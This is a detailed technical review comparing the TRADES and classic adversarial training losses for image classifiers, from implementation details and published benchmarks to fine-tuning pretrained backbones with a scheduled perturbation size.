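Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, includes a version of the TRADES attack that starts from the same 0.001 noise and maximises the KL divergence. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* instead uses the Classic AT attack for both losses, so APGD maximises the cross-entropy with the true label, and the KL divergence is used only in the weight update. This makes the comparison cleaner because the two training procedures differ only in how they use the attacked images, but the benchmark's TRADES isn't quite the method in Algorithm 1. The trainer for adversarial weight perturbation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another open-source library, takes the attack as an argument, so the user chooses it.

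A cross-entropy attack can start from the clean image without added noise, because the loss's gradient with respect to the scores, $p'-y$, isn't zero there unless the network is already certain of the right answer.

The cross-entropy and KL attacks differ most on images that the network misclassifies. Suppose the true label is class 1, the clean prediction is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the attacker can reach either (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) or (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The cross-entropy is 2.30 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so a cross-entropy attack chooses the first. The divergence from the clean prediction is 0.045 for the first and 0.097 for the second, so a KL attack chooses the second, even though it gives the correct class more probability. In training, the divergence term's gradient on the attacked image moves the prediction back toward the clean one, which lowers the correct class's score after the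 KL attack but raises it after the cross-entropy attack.

This matters little once a network has fitted its training images, but it could matter more early in fine-tuning, when the new head misclassifies most of them.

The theory behind TRADES supports using the KL attack, because the stability term in the bound contains the largest change in the prediction anywhere within ε. A cross-entropy attack maximises the loss on the true label instead, so it generally finds a smaller divergence but concentrates on changes that would make the network's correct answers wrong.

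### The order of the KL arguments

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$ are different penalties. Zhang and colleagues say one can exchange the two predictions in the divergence term, and their notation doesn't make clear which order they mean. The target comes second in their clean term, $\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y)$, so by the same convention $\mathcal{L}(f(X),f(X'))$ would make the attacked prediction the target. But when $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, their remark about the zero gradient is true in general only if the clean prediction is the target.

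Code is also easy to misread, because PyTorch's KL function takes the target as its second argument. Torchattacks passes the attacked prediction first and the clean one second, which computes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of TRADES runs that go wrong, uses one argument order in its equation and the opposite order in its algorithm.

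The order hardly matters for small changes. If an attack moves the prediction from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the divergence is 0.208 in the usual order and 0.234 in reverse. The gap widens when a confident prediction becomes uncertain. Going from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.64 in the usual order and 1.61 in reverse, so with the same β, the reverse order makes the penalty on this image two and a half times as large.

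The gradients differ even more when an attack succeeds completely. Take a correct clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an attacked prediction of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). At β = 1, the divergence term has these gradients on the score of the true class:

| Penalty | On the attacked image | On the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p')$ | −0.69 | +0.95 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\Vert\,p)$ | −0.06 | +0.69 |

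Training moves scores in the opposite direction to their gradients, so both penalties lower the true class's score on the clean image, but only the usual order also raises it substantially on the attacked image. The reversed penalty makes the two predictions agree mostly by worsening the clean one.

### Gradients through the clean prediction

The right-hand column of that table applies only if the gradient flows through the clean prediction, as it does in Algorithm 1. A programmer can instead detach the clean prediction, treating it as a constant. The divergence term's gradient then flows only through the prediction on the attacked image, and the clean prediction serves as a soft label.

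With the usual order, detaching removes the gradient that can lower a correct class's score on the clean image at high β. With the reversed order, it would remove nearly all of the penalty's effect in the example above. Like most published formulas, the one in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is compatible with either treatment, so a reader has to check the code.

Detaching the clean prediction during the attack is a separate choice, and it is harmless. The attack changes only the attacked image, so the clean prediction stays constant. Torchattacks computes it once and detaches it. A user's training loop in *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, recomputes it at every step without detaching it. If the network behaves the same way on each pass, both versions produce the same attack and differ only in how much computation they use.

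### Batch normalisation

A batch normalisation layer rescales values inside a network using a mean and a variance. In train mode, it computes these from the current batch and updates a running average of them. The finished model runs in eval mode, where the layer uses the running average instead.

TRADES crafts its attacks in eval mode, while the Classic AT implementations of Mądry and colleagues and of Rice and colleagues use train mode, according to the guide to *Bag of Tricks for AT*, a code release on adversarial training settings. Eval mode keeps partly attacked images out of the running average, which train mode updates at every attack step. It also keeps each image's prediction from depending on the other images in the batch, which the attack is changing at the same time.

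Comparing the two losses by running each one's original code therefore changes the normalisation mode as well. The same guide rates the normalisation mode as useful and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, as critical. Earlier methods used weight decay values from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and according to the guide, even slightly different values can change robustness a lot. Part of a published gap between Classic AT and TRADES may come from differences in these settings.

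In the weight update, TRADES uses both a clean and an attacked batch, so the batch norm statistics also depend on how the code combines them. If the code passes them through the network separately in train mode, each batch gets its own mean and variance, and the running average blends the two. If the code joins them into one batch, they share the same statistics. Classic AT has only the attacked batch, so its running average describes attacked images even though the finished model will mostly see clean ones.

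The question doesn't arise for many recent backbones, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt, because they use layer normalisation, which treats each image on its own and has no such modes. It still applies to ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, which people continue to fine-tune.

### Memory and computation

Computing gradients for the weights requires keeping the intermediate values from the forward pass. Classic AT keeps these values only for the attacked batch, while TRADES, as usually written, keeps them for both the clean and attacked batches because both predictions enter one loss. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* identifies this as a limitation of existing implementations that matters most for large networks. Total memory less than doubles because the weights and optimiser state take no extra space, but the intermediate values often take up most of the memory.

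The loss doesn't require keeping both batches' activations in memory at once. If the code detaches the clean prediction in the divergence term, it can process the clean term first, free that memory, and then process the attacked batch. If it doesn't detach, it can compute both predictions without storing activations, compute the loss gradients with respect to the scores, and then run each batch again separately to backpropagate them. This takes two extra forward passes. The simplest solution is to process smaller batches and add up their gradients before each update, which gives the same result as a large batch except with batch normalisation.

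The extra computation is smaller than the extra memory. Suppose a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. With ten attack steps, each Classic AT update then takes as much computation as 33 forward passes. A TRADES update takes as much as 36 with a cross-entropy attack, 37 with a KL attack that computes the clean prediction once, and 46 if the attack recomputes that prediction at every step, as in the forum thread.

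### How β = 6 became a common default

Zhang and colleagues tested ten values of β on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. They trained it for 100 epochs from random weights with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, then measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031. Seven of the ten settings show the pattern:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
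|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. In the last step, from 4 to 5, clean accuracy falls three times as much as robust accuracy rises. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls only from 99.41% to 99.16% as β goes from 0.1 to 5. The authors suggest that this is because the task is easier.

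The sweep stops at β = 5, so it doesn't include β = 6, the value that became popular. For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose β = 1 and β = 6 and trained a much larger network, a WideResNet-34-10. It reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. Raising β therefore gained about two points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, a much better trade-off than with the small network. The 56.61% became the paper's headline result on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues released the β = 6 model for others to attack. This made β = 6 an obvious choice for later researchers who wanted a standard TRADES baseline.

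Setting β = 6 suited a large network, ten classes, 50,000 training images and a contest over robust accuracy. But in the guide to their code, Zhang and colleagues recommend anything from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning at β = 1 puts more weight on clean accuracy, so one should expect lower robust accuracy than published β = 6 results suggest. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses β = 1 because classic AT has no such weight to tune, and the benchmark's designers thought that tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage.

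Attacks submitted later reduced the released model's robust accuracy to 52.92%. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 had lowered it by only 0.18 points, so the original figure was too high because of the kind of attack used. Weak attacks can also reverse the ranking of β = 1 and β = 6. Under an attack based on the L-BFGS optimiser, the β = 1 model kept 84.41% accuracy and the β = 6 model 81.58%, because the attack barely affected either model and the β = 1 model has higher clean accuracy.

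The same value of β doesn't always give the same penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe the sweep as using cross-entropy for both terms, and a cross-entropy between predictions also penalises uncertainty on the clean image. For a clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), that extra part is 0.80, nearly four times the KL divergence of 0.208 in the earlier example, and β multiplies both. Averaging can also change the penalty. The "mean" setting in PyTorch's KL function divides by the number of classes as well as the number of images, so with 100 classes, a nominal β of 6 would act like 0.06.

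### Runs that look robust and aren't

Some TRADES runs produce a network that resists PGD but not stronger attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* reports that PGD accuracy on validation images is sometimes far higher than AutoAttack accuracy on test images. This can happen in one run and not in another with similar settings. The paper attributes it to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards the changes that would fool it, so PGD fails to find them even though they exist.

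Training can produce such a network because TRADES computes the divergence term only on the perturbations that the training attack finds. Training can lower the term by making the network's predictions stable within ε, or by making it harder for that attack to find the perturbations that change them.

The study finds the problem more often with lower β, smaller batches, higher learning rates and more classes, with CIFAR-100 worse than CIFAR-10. It detects bad runs in two ways. One compares accuracy under ten-step PGD with accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. PGD has more information and should normally do more damage, so a network that withstands PGD better than Square Attack is suspect. The other is a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an attacked image $x'$ and the gradient $g$ of the attack's loss there, it is

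$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x')=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,\;g\rangle$$

A pixel value that has already moved by ε in the direction of its gradient adds nothing to FOSC. One that hasn't moved adds ε times the size of its gradient, and one that has moved by ε against its gradient adds twice that. A high FOSC therefore means the attack stopped where, judging by the gradient, the loss could still increase a lot, which is a sign of a jagged loss surface. FOSC is close to zero when the gradient vanishes, so it wouldn't reveal that kind of masking.

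Some bad runs recover on their own during training, which led to the proposed remedy of adding Gaussian noise to the training images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. The study also tested adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs, but it didn't help. Replacing the KL attack with a cross-entropy attack removed the problem but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. This suggests that the problem comes largely from the KL attack and that the divergence penalty alone doesn't cause it.

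The finding appears to have drawn no published reply, so it rests on one group's experiments. It also doesn't show that TRADES is less stable in general. When *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* trained networks on completely random labels, TRADES converged, but Classic AT could fail to converge, with unstable gradients. Only the clean term in TRADES uses the labels, and ordinary training can easily memorise random labels.

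Fine-tuning meets several of the risky conditions. Small datasets often have many classes, the memory needed for two forward passes leads people to use smaller batches, and lowering β to protect clean accuracy adds another risk. But fine-tuning usually uses much lower learning rates than the 0.1 common in training from random weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses a low β and up to 196 classes, but also a cross-entropy attack and batches of about a thousand images, so its TRADES runs are probably safer than the low β and number of classes alone would suggest.

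The danger is greatest when someone uses PGD accuracy to choose which version of a model to keep, because this favours the versions whose robustness PGD overestimates. Running Square Attack on a few hundred validation images would catch many of these cases and needs no backward passes.

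## What comparisons of models trained from scratch found

TRADES became popular after a 2019 comparison in which its robust accuracy was nearly ten percentage points higher than that of Classic AT. Other researchers soon showed that most of this lead came from differences in training settings. With matched settings, TRADES gains one to two points of robust accuracy over Classic AT and loses about as much clean accuracy. The best-controlled comparisons date from 2020 and use only CIFAR-10, so they are not a good guide to current models.

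### The 2019 comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared the losses on a WideResNet-34-10, using a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031:

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classic AT | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 |

At β = 6, TRADES had 9.6 points higher robust accuracy than Classic AT and 2.4 points lower clean accuracy. At β = 1, both accuracies were higher with TRADES, but by much smaller margins. On MNIST, robust accuracy was nearly the same, at 96.01% for Classic AT and 96.07% for TRADES with β = 6.

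According to their appendix, Zhang and colleagues took the Classic AT row from an earlier paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, not from a matched experiment. But they also trained their own Classic AT model on the same network for another test, and it reached 85.49% clean and 47.66% robust accuracy. Compared with that model, TRADES at β = 6 still has nine points higher robust accuracy and only 0.6 points lower clean accuracy, so the use of borrowed figures doesn't explain the gap.

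Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the same network, with the same batch size and learning rate, on an older loss that adds the cross-entropy on attacked images to the cross-entropy on clean ones. This loss has the same clean term as TRADES, but it compares the attacked prediction with the label rather than with the clean prediction. It reached 85.25% clean and 45.89% robust accuracy. Taken alone, this is decent evidence that the divergence term helps, although the older loss might have done better with different settings.

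Their transfer attacks are less informative. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another. Against perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network, Classic AT kept 84.39% accuracy and TRADES at β = 1 kept 87.60%. Each model lost only about one point from its clean accuracy, so nearly all of TRADES's three-point lead comes from its higher clean accuracy.

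TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. The organisers ran the five best attacks against each defence on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and scored the defence by the average $\ell_2$ size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. The attackers could see only the predicted labels. The TRADES entry came first of about 2,000 submissions, scoring 11.41% above the runner-up. The margin can't be credited to the loss alone, because the entries differed in much more than their losses.

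### Early stopping

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that training for longer greatly reduces robust accuracy on new images in adversarial training, whereas it rarely hurts accuracy in ordinary training. Robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then declines while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting.

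In a repeat of the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, the robust accuracy of Classic AT peaked at 56.8% during training and ended about eight points lower, at 48.6%. Robust accuracy also fell from its peak on other datasets, by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 22.8 points on ImageNet at ε = 4/255.

TRADES also overfits: in a rerun of the released code, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. The published TRADES model came from near the peak, because the original code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. Mądry and colleagues had trained Classic AT for 200 epochs without early stopping. The 2019 table therefore compared a TRADES model from near its peak with a Classic AT model trained well past its peak.

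Rice and colleagues then gave Classic AT the same benefit. Its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues used, about one percentage point above the published TRADES figure. Under Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger version of PGD, Classic AT reached 56.8% and TRADES reached 55.0%.

This comparison has two problems, though neither seems large. They describe their network as the one used for TRADES, but it had 28 layers and the original had 34. Larger networks are usually more robust, so the smaller size probably put Classic AT at a disadvantage. They also chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images, which inflates the result. To measure this effect, they trained a smaller network and chose the checkpoint using 1,000 images held out from the training set. That checkpoint reached 53.1% robust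 accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen on the test set.

A more important limitation is that all of these figures were measured with PGD. In the matched experiments below, Classic AT compares more favorably with TRADES under PGD than under AutoAttack.

Early stopping also can't explain all of the improvement in Classic AT, because the model that Rice and colleagues trained to the end still did better than the one from Mądry and colleagues.

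### How far retuning moved Classic AT

In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) tested several versions of Classic AT against a 20-step attack as baselines for their new method. The model released by Mądry and colleagues kept 45.88% accuracy under attack. One that Dong and colleagues trained themselves reached 50.03%. A third, which used the settings of Rice and colleagues on a WideResNet-34-10, reached 54.52%, with 86.41% clean accuracy. All three used the same loss, but their accuracy under attack varied by 8.6 points, nearly as much as the original gap between Classic AT and TRADES.

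They also reran the official TRADES code:

| Model | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic AT, retuned | 86.41 | 54.52 | 54.20 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.99 | 51.08 | 48.41 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.02 | 56.06 | 54.49 |

TRADES at β = 6 is now only 1.5 points more robust than Classic AT under 20 steps and 0.3 points under 100, and its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower. At β = 1, TRADES has higher clean accuracy, but Classic AT is clearly more robust, which reverses the 2019 robustness result. This still isn't a fair test, because Classic AT had been retuned while the TRADES code kept its original settings.

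### Weight decay matters more than the loss

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested both losses under the same settings. They had compared the training settings of 21 published methods on CIFAR-10 and found little agreement. The methods trained for 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images and three different values of weight decay. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.

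The difference in weight decay affected AutoAttack accuracy more than the choice of loss did. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on a WideResNet-34-10 increased AutoAttack accuracy from 48.72% to 52.19% for Classic AT and from 50.94% to 53.83% for TRADES. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in both cases, so someone who tuned weight decay on clean images would have had no reason to pick the better value.

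Pang and colleagues report the two losses in separate tables, but six settings appear in both at ε = 8/255. "Batch norm mode" below is the mode used while computing the attack:

| Network | Weight decay | Batch norm mode | Classic AT, clean / AutoAttack (%) | TRADES, clean / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | train | 86.14 / 48.72 | 84.50 / 50.94 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | train | 86.07 / 52.19 | 84.04 / 53.83 |
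| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | eval | 87.38 / 51.93 | 85.48 / 53.80 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | train | 86.73 / 49.03 | 84.50 / 51.18 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | train | 86.97 / 53.26 | 85.87 / 54.22 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | eval | 87.62 / 53.14 | 86.43 / 54.39 |

TRADES is more robust than classic adversarial training in every row, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, but its clean accuracy is 1.1 to 2.2 points lower. Within each row the gain and the loss are nearly equal, so the results show a tradeoff more than an overall improvement. They are the best evidence on the two losses for models trained from random weights.

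The table also shows that a careless comparison, using the settings from each method's original code, would favor Classic AT on both clean and AutoAttack accuracy. On the smaller network, Classic AT with the settings of Rice and colleagues (0.0005, train mode) reaches 86.07% clean and 52.19% AutoAttack accuracy, while TRADES with its own settings (0.0002, eval mode) reaches 85.17% and 51.54%.

A single row is weak evidence. Pang and colleagues also trained TRADES at ε = 0.031, which is 1.2% smaller than 8/255. The smaller limit should make attacks slightly less damaging, but on the WideResNet-34-10 the change in AutoAttack accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.8. Reruns of the same setting could plausibly differ by about half a point, and sampling 10,000 test images adds a standard error of about half a point to each accuracy. TRADES's lead is believable mainly because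 it appears in all six rows.

The comparison looks different under PGD. On the larger network with a weight decay of 0.0005 and train mode, Classic AT reaches 57.57% under ten-step PGD and TRADES 57.40%, but TRADES is 0.96 points ahead under AutoAttack. In all six rows, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers Classic AT's accuracy by more than TRADES's, or by about the same amount. So the one-point PGD lead that Rice and colleagues found for Classic AT might well have shrunk or disappeared under AutoAttack. But PGD can also badly overestimate the robustness of TRADES, as it did in the unstable runs described in the previous section.

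### Softer labels recover part of the difference

Another experiment by Pang and colleagues suggests that some of TRADES's remaining advantage comes from an effect similar to label smoothing, which sets the target for the true class somewhat below 1 and divides the remainder among the other classes. On the WideResNet-34-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005 and train mode, smoothing of 0.2 raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Classic AT from 52.19% to 53.00%. TRADES reached 53.83% in the same setting, so smoothing closed about half the gap. The clean accuracy of Classic AT stayed at 86.1%, two points above TRADES.

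TRADES also trains the model towards soft targets on attacked images, so the result is consistent with part of TRADES's benefit coming from not training the model to be certain about those images. However, the result comes from only one set of runs, and smoothing of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4 gave slightly smaller gains. Pang and colleagues attribute the effect to better-calibrated confidence and warn that label smoothing can mask gradients. Masking is a less likely explanation here because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack.

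Two other training choices each changed robust accuracy by about three times the largest difference between the losses in the matched table. On a ResNet-18, replacing stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, an optimiser commonly used for transformers, lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 42.39%. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, and raised the best robust accuracy of Classic AT under PGD from 53.3% to 59.8%.

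### A citation that doesn't settle the question

The from-scratch comparison that Heuillet and colleagues cite in favour of TRADES is *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a study of network architecture. Liu and colleagues trained 20 architectures, from ResNets to vision transformers, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used Classic AT with $\ell_\infty$ attacks at ε = 8/255, then tested the models under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks as well.

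Architecture made a very large difference. After training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet kept 45.40% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ version of AutoAttack, and PVTv2, a transformer, kept 38.18%. When an image counted as robust only if it survived every attack in all three norms, the ResNet kept only 14.32% and PVTv2 kept 33.54%. A comparison of losses on one architecture and one norm could miss such a reversal.

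To check these findings, Liu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with TRADES and observed similar differences between architectures. They give no margin between TRADES and Classic AT for this check, which covers only CIFAR-10. The similarity is useful to know, but it gives little reason to prefer TRADES. They also trained every model with AdamW, which did badly in tests by Pang and colleagues, although those tests used a different learning-rate schedule.

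### TRADES as a starting point in 2025 and 2026

Researchers kept using TRADES after the correction. Pang and colleagues, whose work explained away most of its original lead, also reported that their retuned TRADES models beat the best earlier results on the AutoAttack benchmark. Recent papers on losses still build on TRADES or compare their results with it, from the reworked KL term of Cui and colleagues (2025) to *SORA* (2026).

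This popularity is weak evidence that TRADES is the better loss. For instance, Cui and colleagues measured their improvements on CIFAR-100 by comparing one form of the divergence with another. Because that experiment changes only the divergence, it doesn't show whether a Classic AT model tuned equally carefully would have gained as much.

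## What changes when training starts from pretrained weights

TRADES's one- or two-point robustness lead in matched comparisons was measured on networks trained entirely from random weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* questions whether such findings carry over to fine-tuning. That doubt is reasonable because a fine-tuned network starts with an untrained head on top of trained features, usually has far fewer images to learn from, and can lose features worth keeping during training. The results also depend heavily on whether the backbone already resists attacks.

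### An untrained head on trained features

Suppose the new task has 100 classes and the head starts with small random weights. The network then gives every class a probability of about 1% for any image, so the cross-entropy is about ln 100 ≈ 4.605 on both the clean image and the attacked one.

Classic AT therefore starts with a loss of about 4.605. Its gradient on the attacked scores is −0.99 for the true class and +0.01 for each of the others, so the first update already pushes predictions on attacked images towards the correct labels. TRADES also starts at about 4.605, but nearly all of that comes from the clean term. The divergence and its gradient, β(p′ − p), are both almost zero, so the first updates are close to ordinary fine-tuning.

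How close depends on the head's initial weights. When predictions are nearly uniform, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the changes that the attack makes to the scores. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 0.005, and with β = 6 the penalty is only 0.03. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is 0.5 and the penalty is 3, which is no longer negligible beside 4.605. Small head weights keep the score changes small, but they don't weaken the attack. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves the pixels by the full ε even when the gradient is tiny, and it may move the backbone's features a long way. Classic AT then fits the head to those displaced features, while the clean term in TRADES fits it to the features that pretraining produced.

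### Features that an attack can reverse

The difference matters more once the head begins to use the backbone's features. Take a feature that raises the true class's score by some amount on the clean image, and suppose the attack can reverse it, so that the score falls by the same amount instead. All other scores stay at zero. With 100 classes, the losses are:

| True class's score, clean / attacked | Classic AT | TRADES, β = 6 |
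|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| +0.5 / −0.5 | 5.101 | 4.147 |
| +1.5 / −1.5 | 6.097 | 3.667 |
| +2 / −2 | 6.596 | 3.910 |

Under Classic AT, any use of this feature gives a higher loss than ignoring the image. Under TRADES, the loss falls until the score reaches about 1.5, after which the penalty grows faster than the clean term shrinks. At that score, the true class has a probability of 4.3% and every other class has just under 1%, so the clean prediction is correct, but an attacker can still change it.

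The same property gave the 52% classifier the lower TRADES loss in the striped example. That was a weakness in a final classifier, but it could be useful at the start of fine-tuning because it gives the network a way to begin learning the task.

A feature that the attack weakens but does not reverse also lowers the Classic AT loss. So if this account is right, Classic AT should be slow to start when few of the backbone's useful features survive the attack. It should start more slowly at larger ε and promptly from a robust backbone.

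All of this is reasoning from the formulas. A direct test would fine-tune the same non-robust backbone once with each loss and record clean accuracy after every epoch. The closest experiments used only Classic AT.

### Delayed learning under Classic AT

Ngnawé et al. (ICLR 2026) fine-tuned six non-robust backbones on five datasets for 50 epochs, using a seven-step APGD attack. They considered a network to have started learning the task once its clean validation accuracy exceeded 5%.

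In ordinary fine-tuning, learning starts in the first epoch. With Classic AT at ε = 4/255, it started around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on Cars (196 car models), and after epoch 30 on Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). Larger ε lengthened the delay, and in some runs accuracy never passed 5%. Runs that started learning later tended to have lower final clean accuracy (correlation above 0.9).

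That correlation doesn't prove that the delay causes the poor result, because a backbone whose useful features all break under attack would produce both. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether other factors contribute. But their loss curves fit the account above. When they fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Cars, the clean and attacked losses stayed almost equal for the first 20 epochs, as expected from a network whose predictions hardly depend on the image. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues also report in *LORE* that adversarial fine-tuning of visual encoders is often unstable early on and that clean performance suffers.

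The loss of accuracy varies a lot between tasks. At ε = 4/255, Classic AT lowered the clean accuracy of Swin and ViT (another transformer) by at least ten points on each of the five datasets, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Even at 1/255, the drop reached 14 points in one case. But on ImageNette, whose ten classes all come from the ImageNet data used to pretrain the backbone, Swin still reached 97.15% clean and 85.07% robust accuracy at 4/255.

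### Raising ε gradually

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to begin with ordinary fine-tuning and bring in the attack slowly. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the target limit and $t$ the epoch, they train with

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$ in a run of 50 epochs. Both values come from Swin on Aircraft, their most severe case. There, ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11, and Classic AT with a fixed ε started learning at about epoch 37 on average.

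Some of their results at ε = 4/255, measured with a ten-step APGD attack, are:

| Backbone and dataset | Fixed ε, clean / robust (%) | Scheduled ε, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.70 / 4.80 | 73.80 / 32.00 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.80 / 1.60 | 90.90 / 74.10 |
| Swin, Caltech | 79.97 / 57.16 | 85.43 / 56.39 |
| Swin, Dogs | 61.89 / 26.89 | 72.70 / 24.32 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech | 67.47 / 40.02 | 76.55 / 34.74 |

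Scheduling ε instead of fixing it raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset. It also greatly raised robust accuracy where training with a fixed ε had failed outright. Where the fixed ε had worked, the schedule often lowered robust accuracy slightly, and the fixed ε gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations. The gains don't appear to come from gradient masking, because the Swin model trained with the schedule on Aircraft still had 31.40% accuracy under AutoAttack.

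To weigh such trade-offs, the study introduces expected robustness, the average accuracy over all attack sizes from zero to ε. On Dogs, the schedule raises expected robustness from 44.17% to 48.50%, even though it lowers robust accuracy. The average is sensible if attack sizes vary at random. But an attacker who can choose the size will always use the full ε, and training with a fixed ε gave higher accuracy against that attacker on Dogs.

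One set of runs, with Swin on Cars at 4/255, separates the effect of the untrained head from other causes:

| Clean training until epoch $T_1$ | Full ε from epoch $T_2$ | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.20 | 31.90 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.30 | 40.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.20 | 29.50 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10 | 48.60 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.70 | 43.20 |

Twelve clean epochs are plenty to train a head, but accuracy still collapsed and never recovered when the attack then jumped straight to full strength. An untrained head therefore can't fully explain the failures. A likelier cause is that the network has by then come to rely heavily on features that the attack can reverse. In the 100-class example, a score of +6 that becomes −6 under attack gives a Classic AT loss of 10.6. Making every prediction uniform would immediately lower the loss to 4.605, but it would also erase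 everything the head has learned.

It is unclear whether TRADES avoids the same collapse. Its penalty is present from the first update and grows as the network comes to rely on fragile features, which is more like a gradual ramp than a sudden switch. But its attack uses the full ε throughout, and collapse still seems possible if the clean term trains the network faster than the penalty can restrain it.

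The schedule should also make the two losses more similar. At ε = 0 there is no attack and the divergence term is zero, so Classic AT and TRADES are the same loss until epoch $T_1$. When the attack begins, the network has already fitted many of its training images, and on fitted images the two losses are nearly equal at β = 1. A comparison at fixed ε could therefore find a gap that mostly disappears with a schedule.

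The fixed-ε results may understate how well a fixed ε can work. The hyperparameter search had a 30-minute budget, although a single run took between 15 minutes and an hour, and the search method drops weak settings early. If a network learns nothing visible for 25 epochs, early results are a poor guide to which learning rate is best. However, Ngnawé and colleagues reused the settings found for fixed ε in the scheduled runs, which ought to favour the fixed ε. For a non-robust ResNet-50 on Caltech at ε = 8/255, *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports 64.66% clean and 39.86% robust accuracy using Classic AT at a fixed ε, compared with 53.59% and 26.78% for Ngnawé and colleagues. The two studies differ in their optimisers, data splits and exact attacks, so the gap can't be attributed to tuning alone, but settings clearly matter.

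### A backbone that is already robust

Robust pretraining removes most of the problem. Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned a robust Swin backbone on Aircraft with Classic AT at 4/255. It reached 74.00% clean and 56.50% robust accuracy, compared with 7.70% and 4.80% for the non-robust backbone. With the robust backbone, the schedule raised clean accuracy to 77.20% but lowered robust accuracy to 49.90%, perhaps because the clean epochs moved the network away from robust features it already had.

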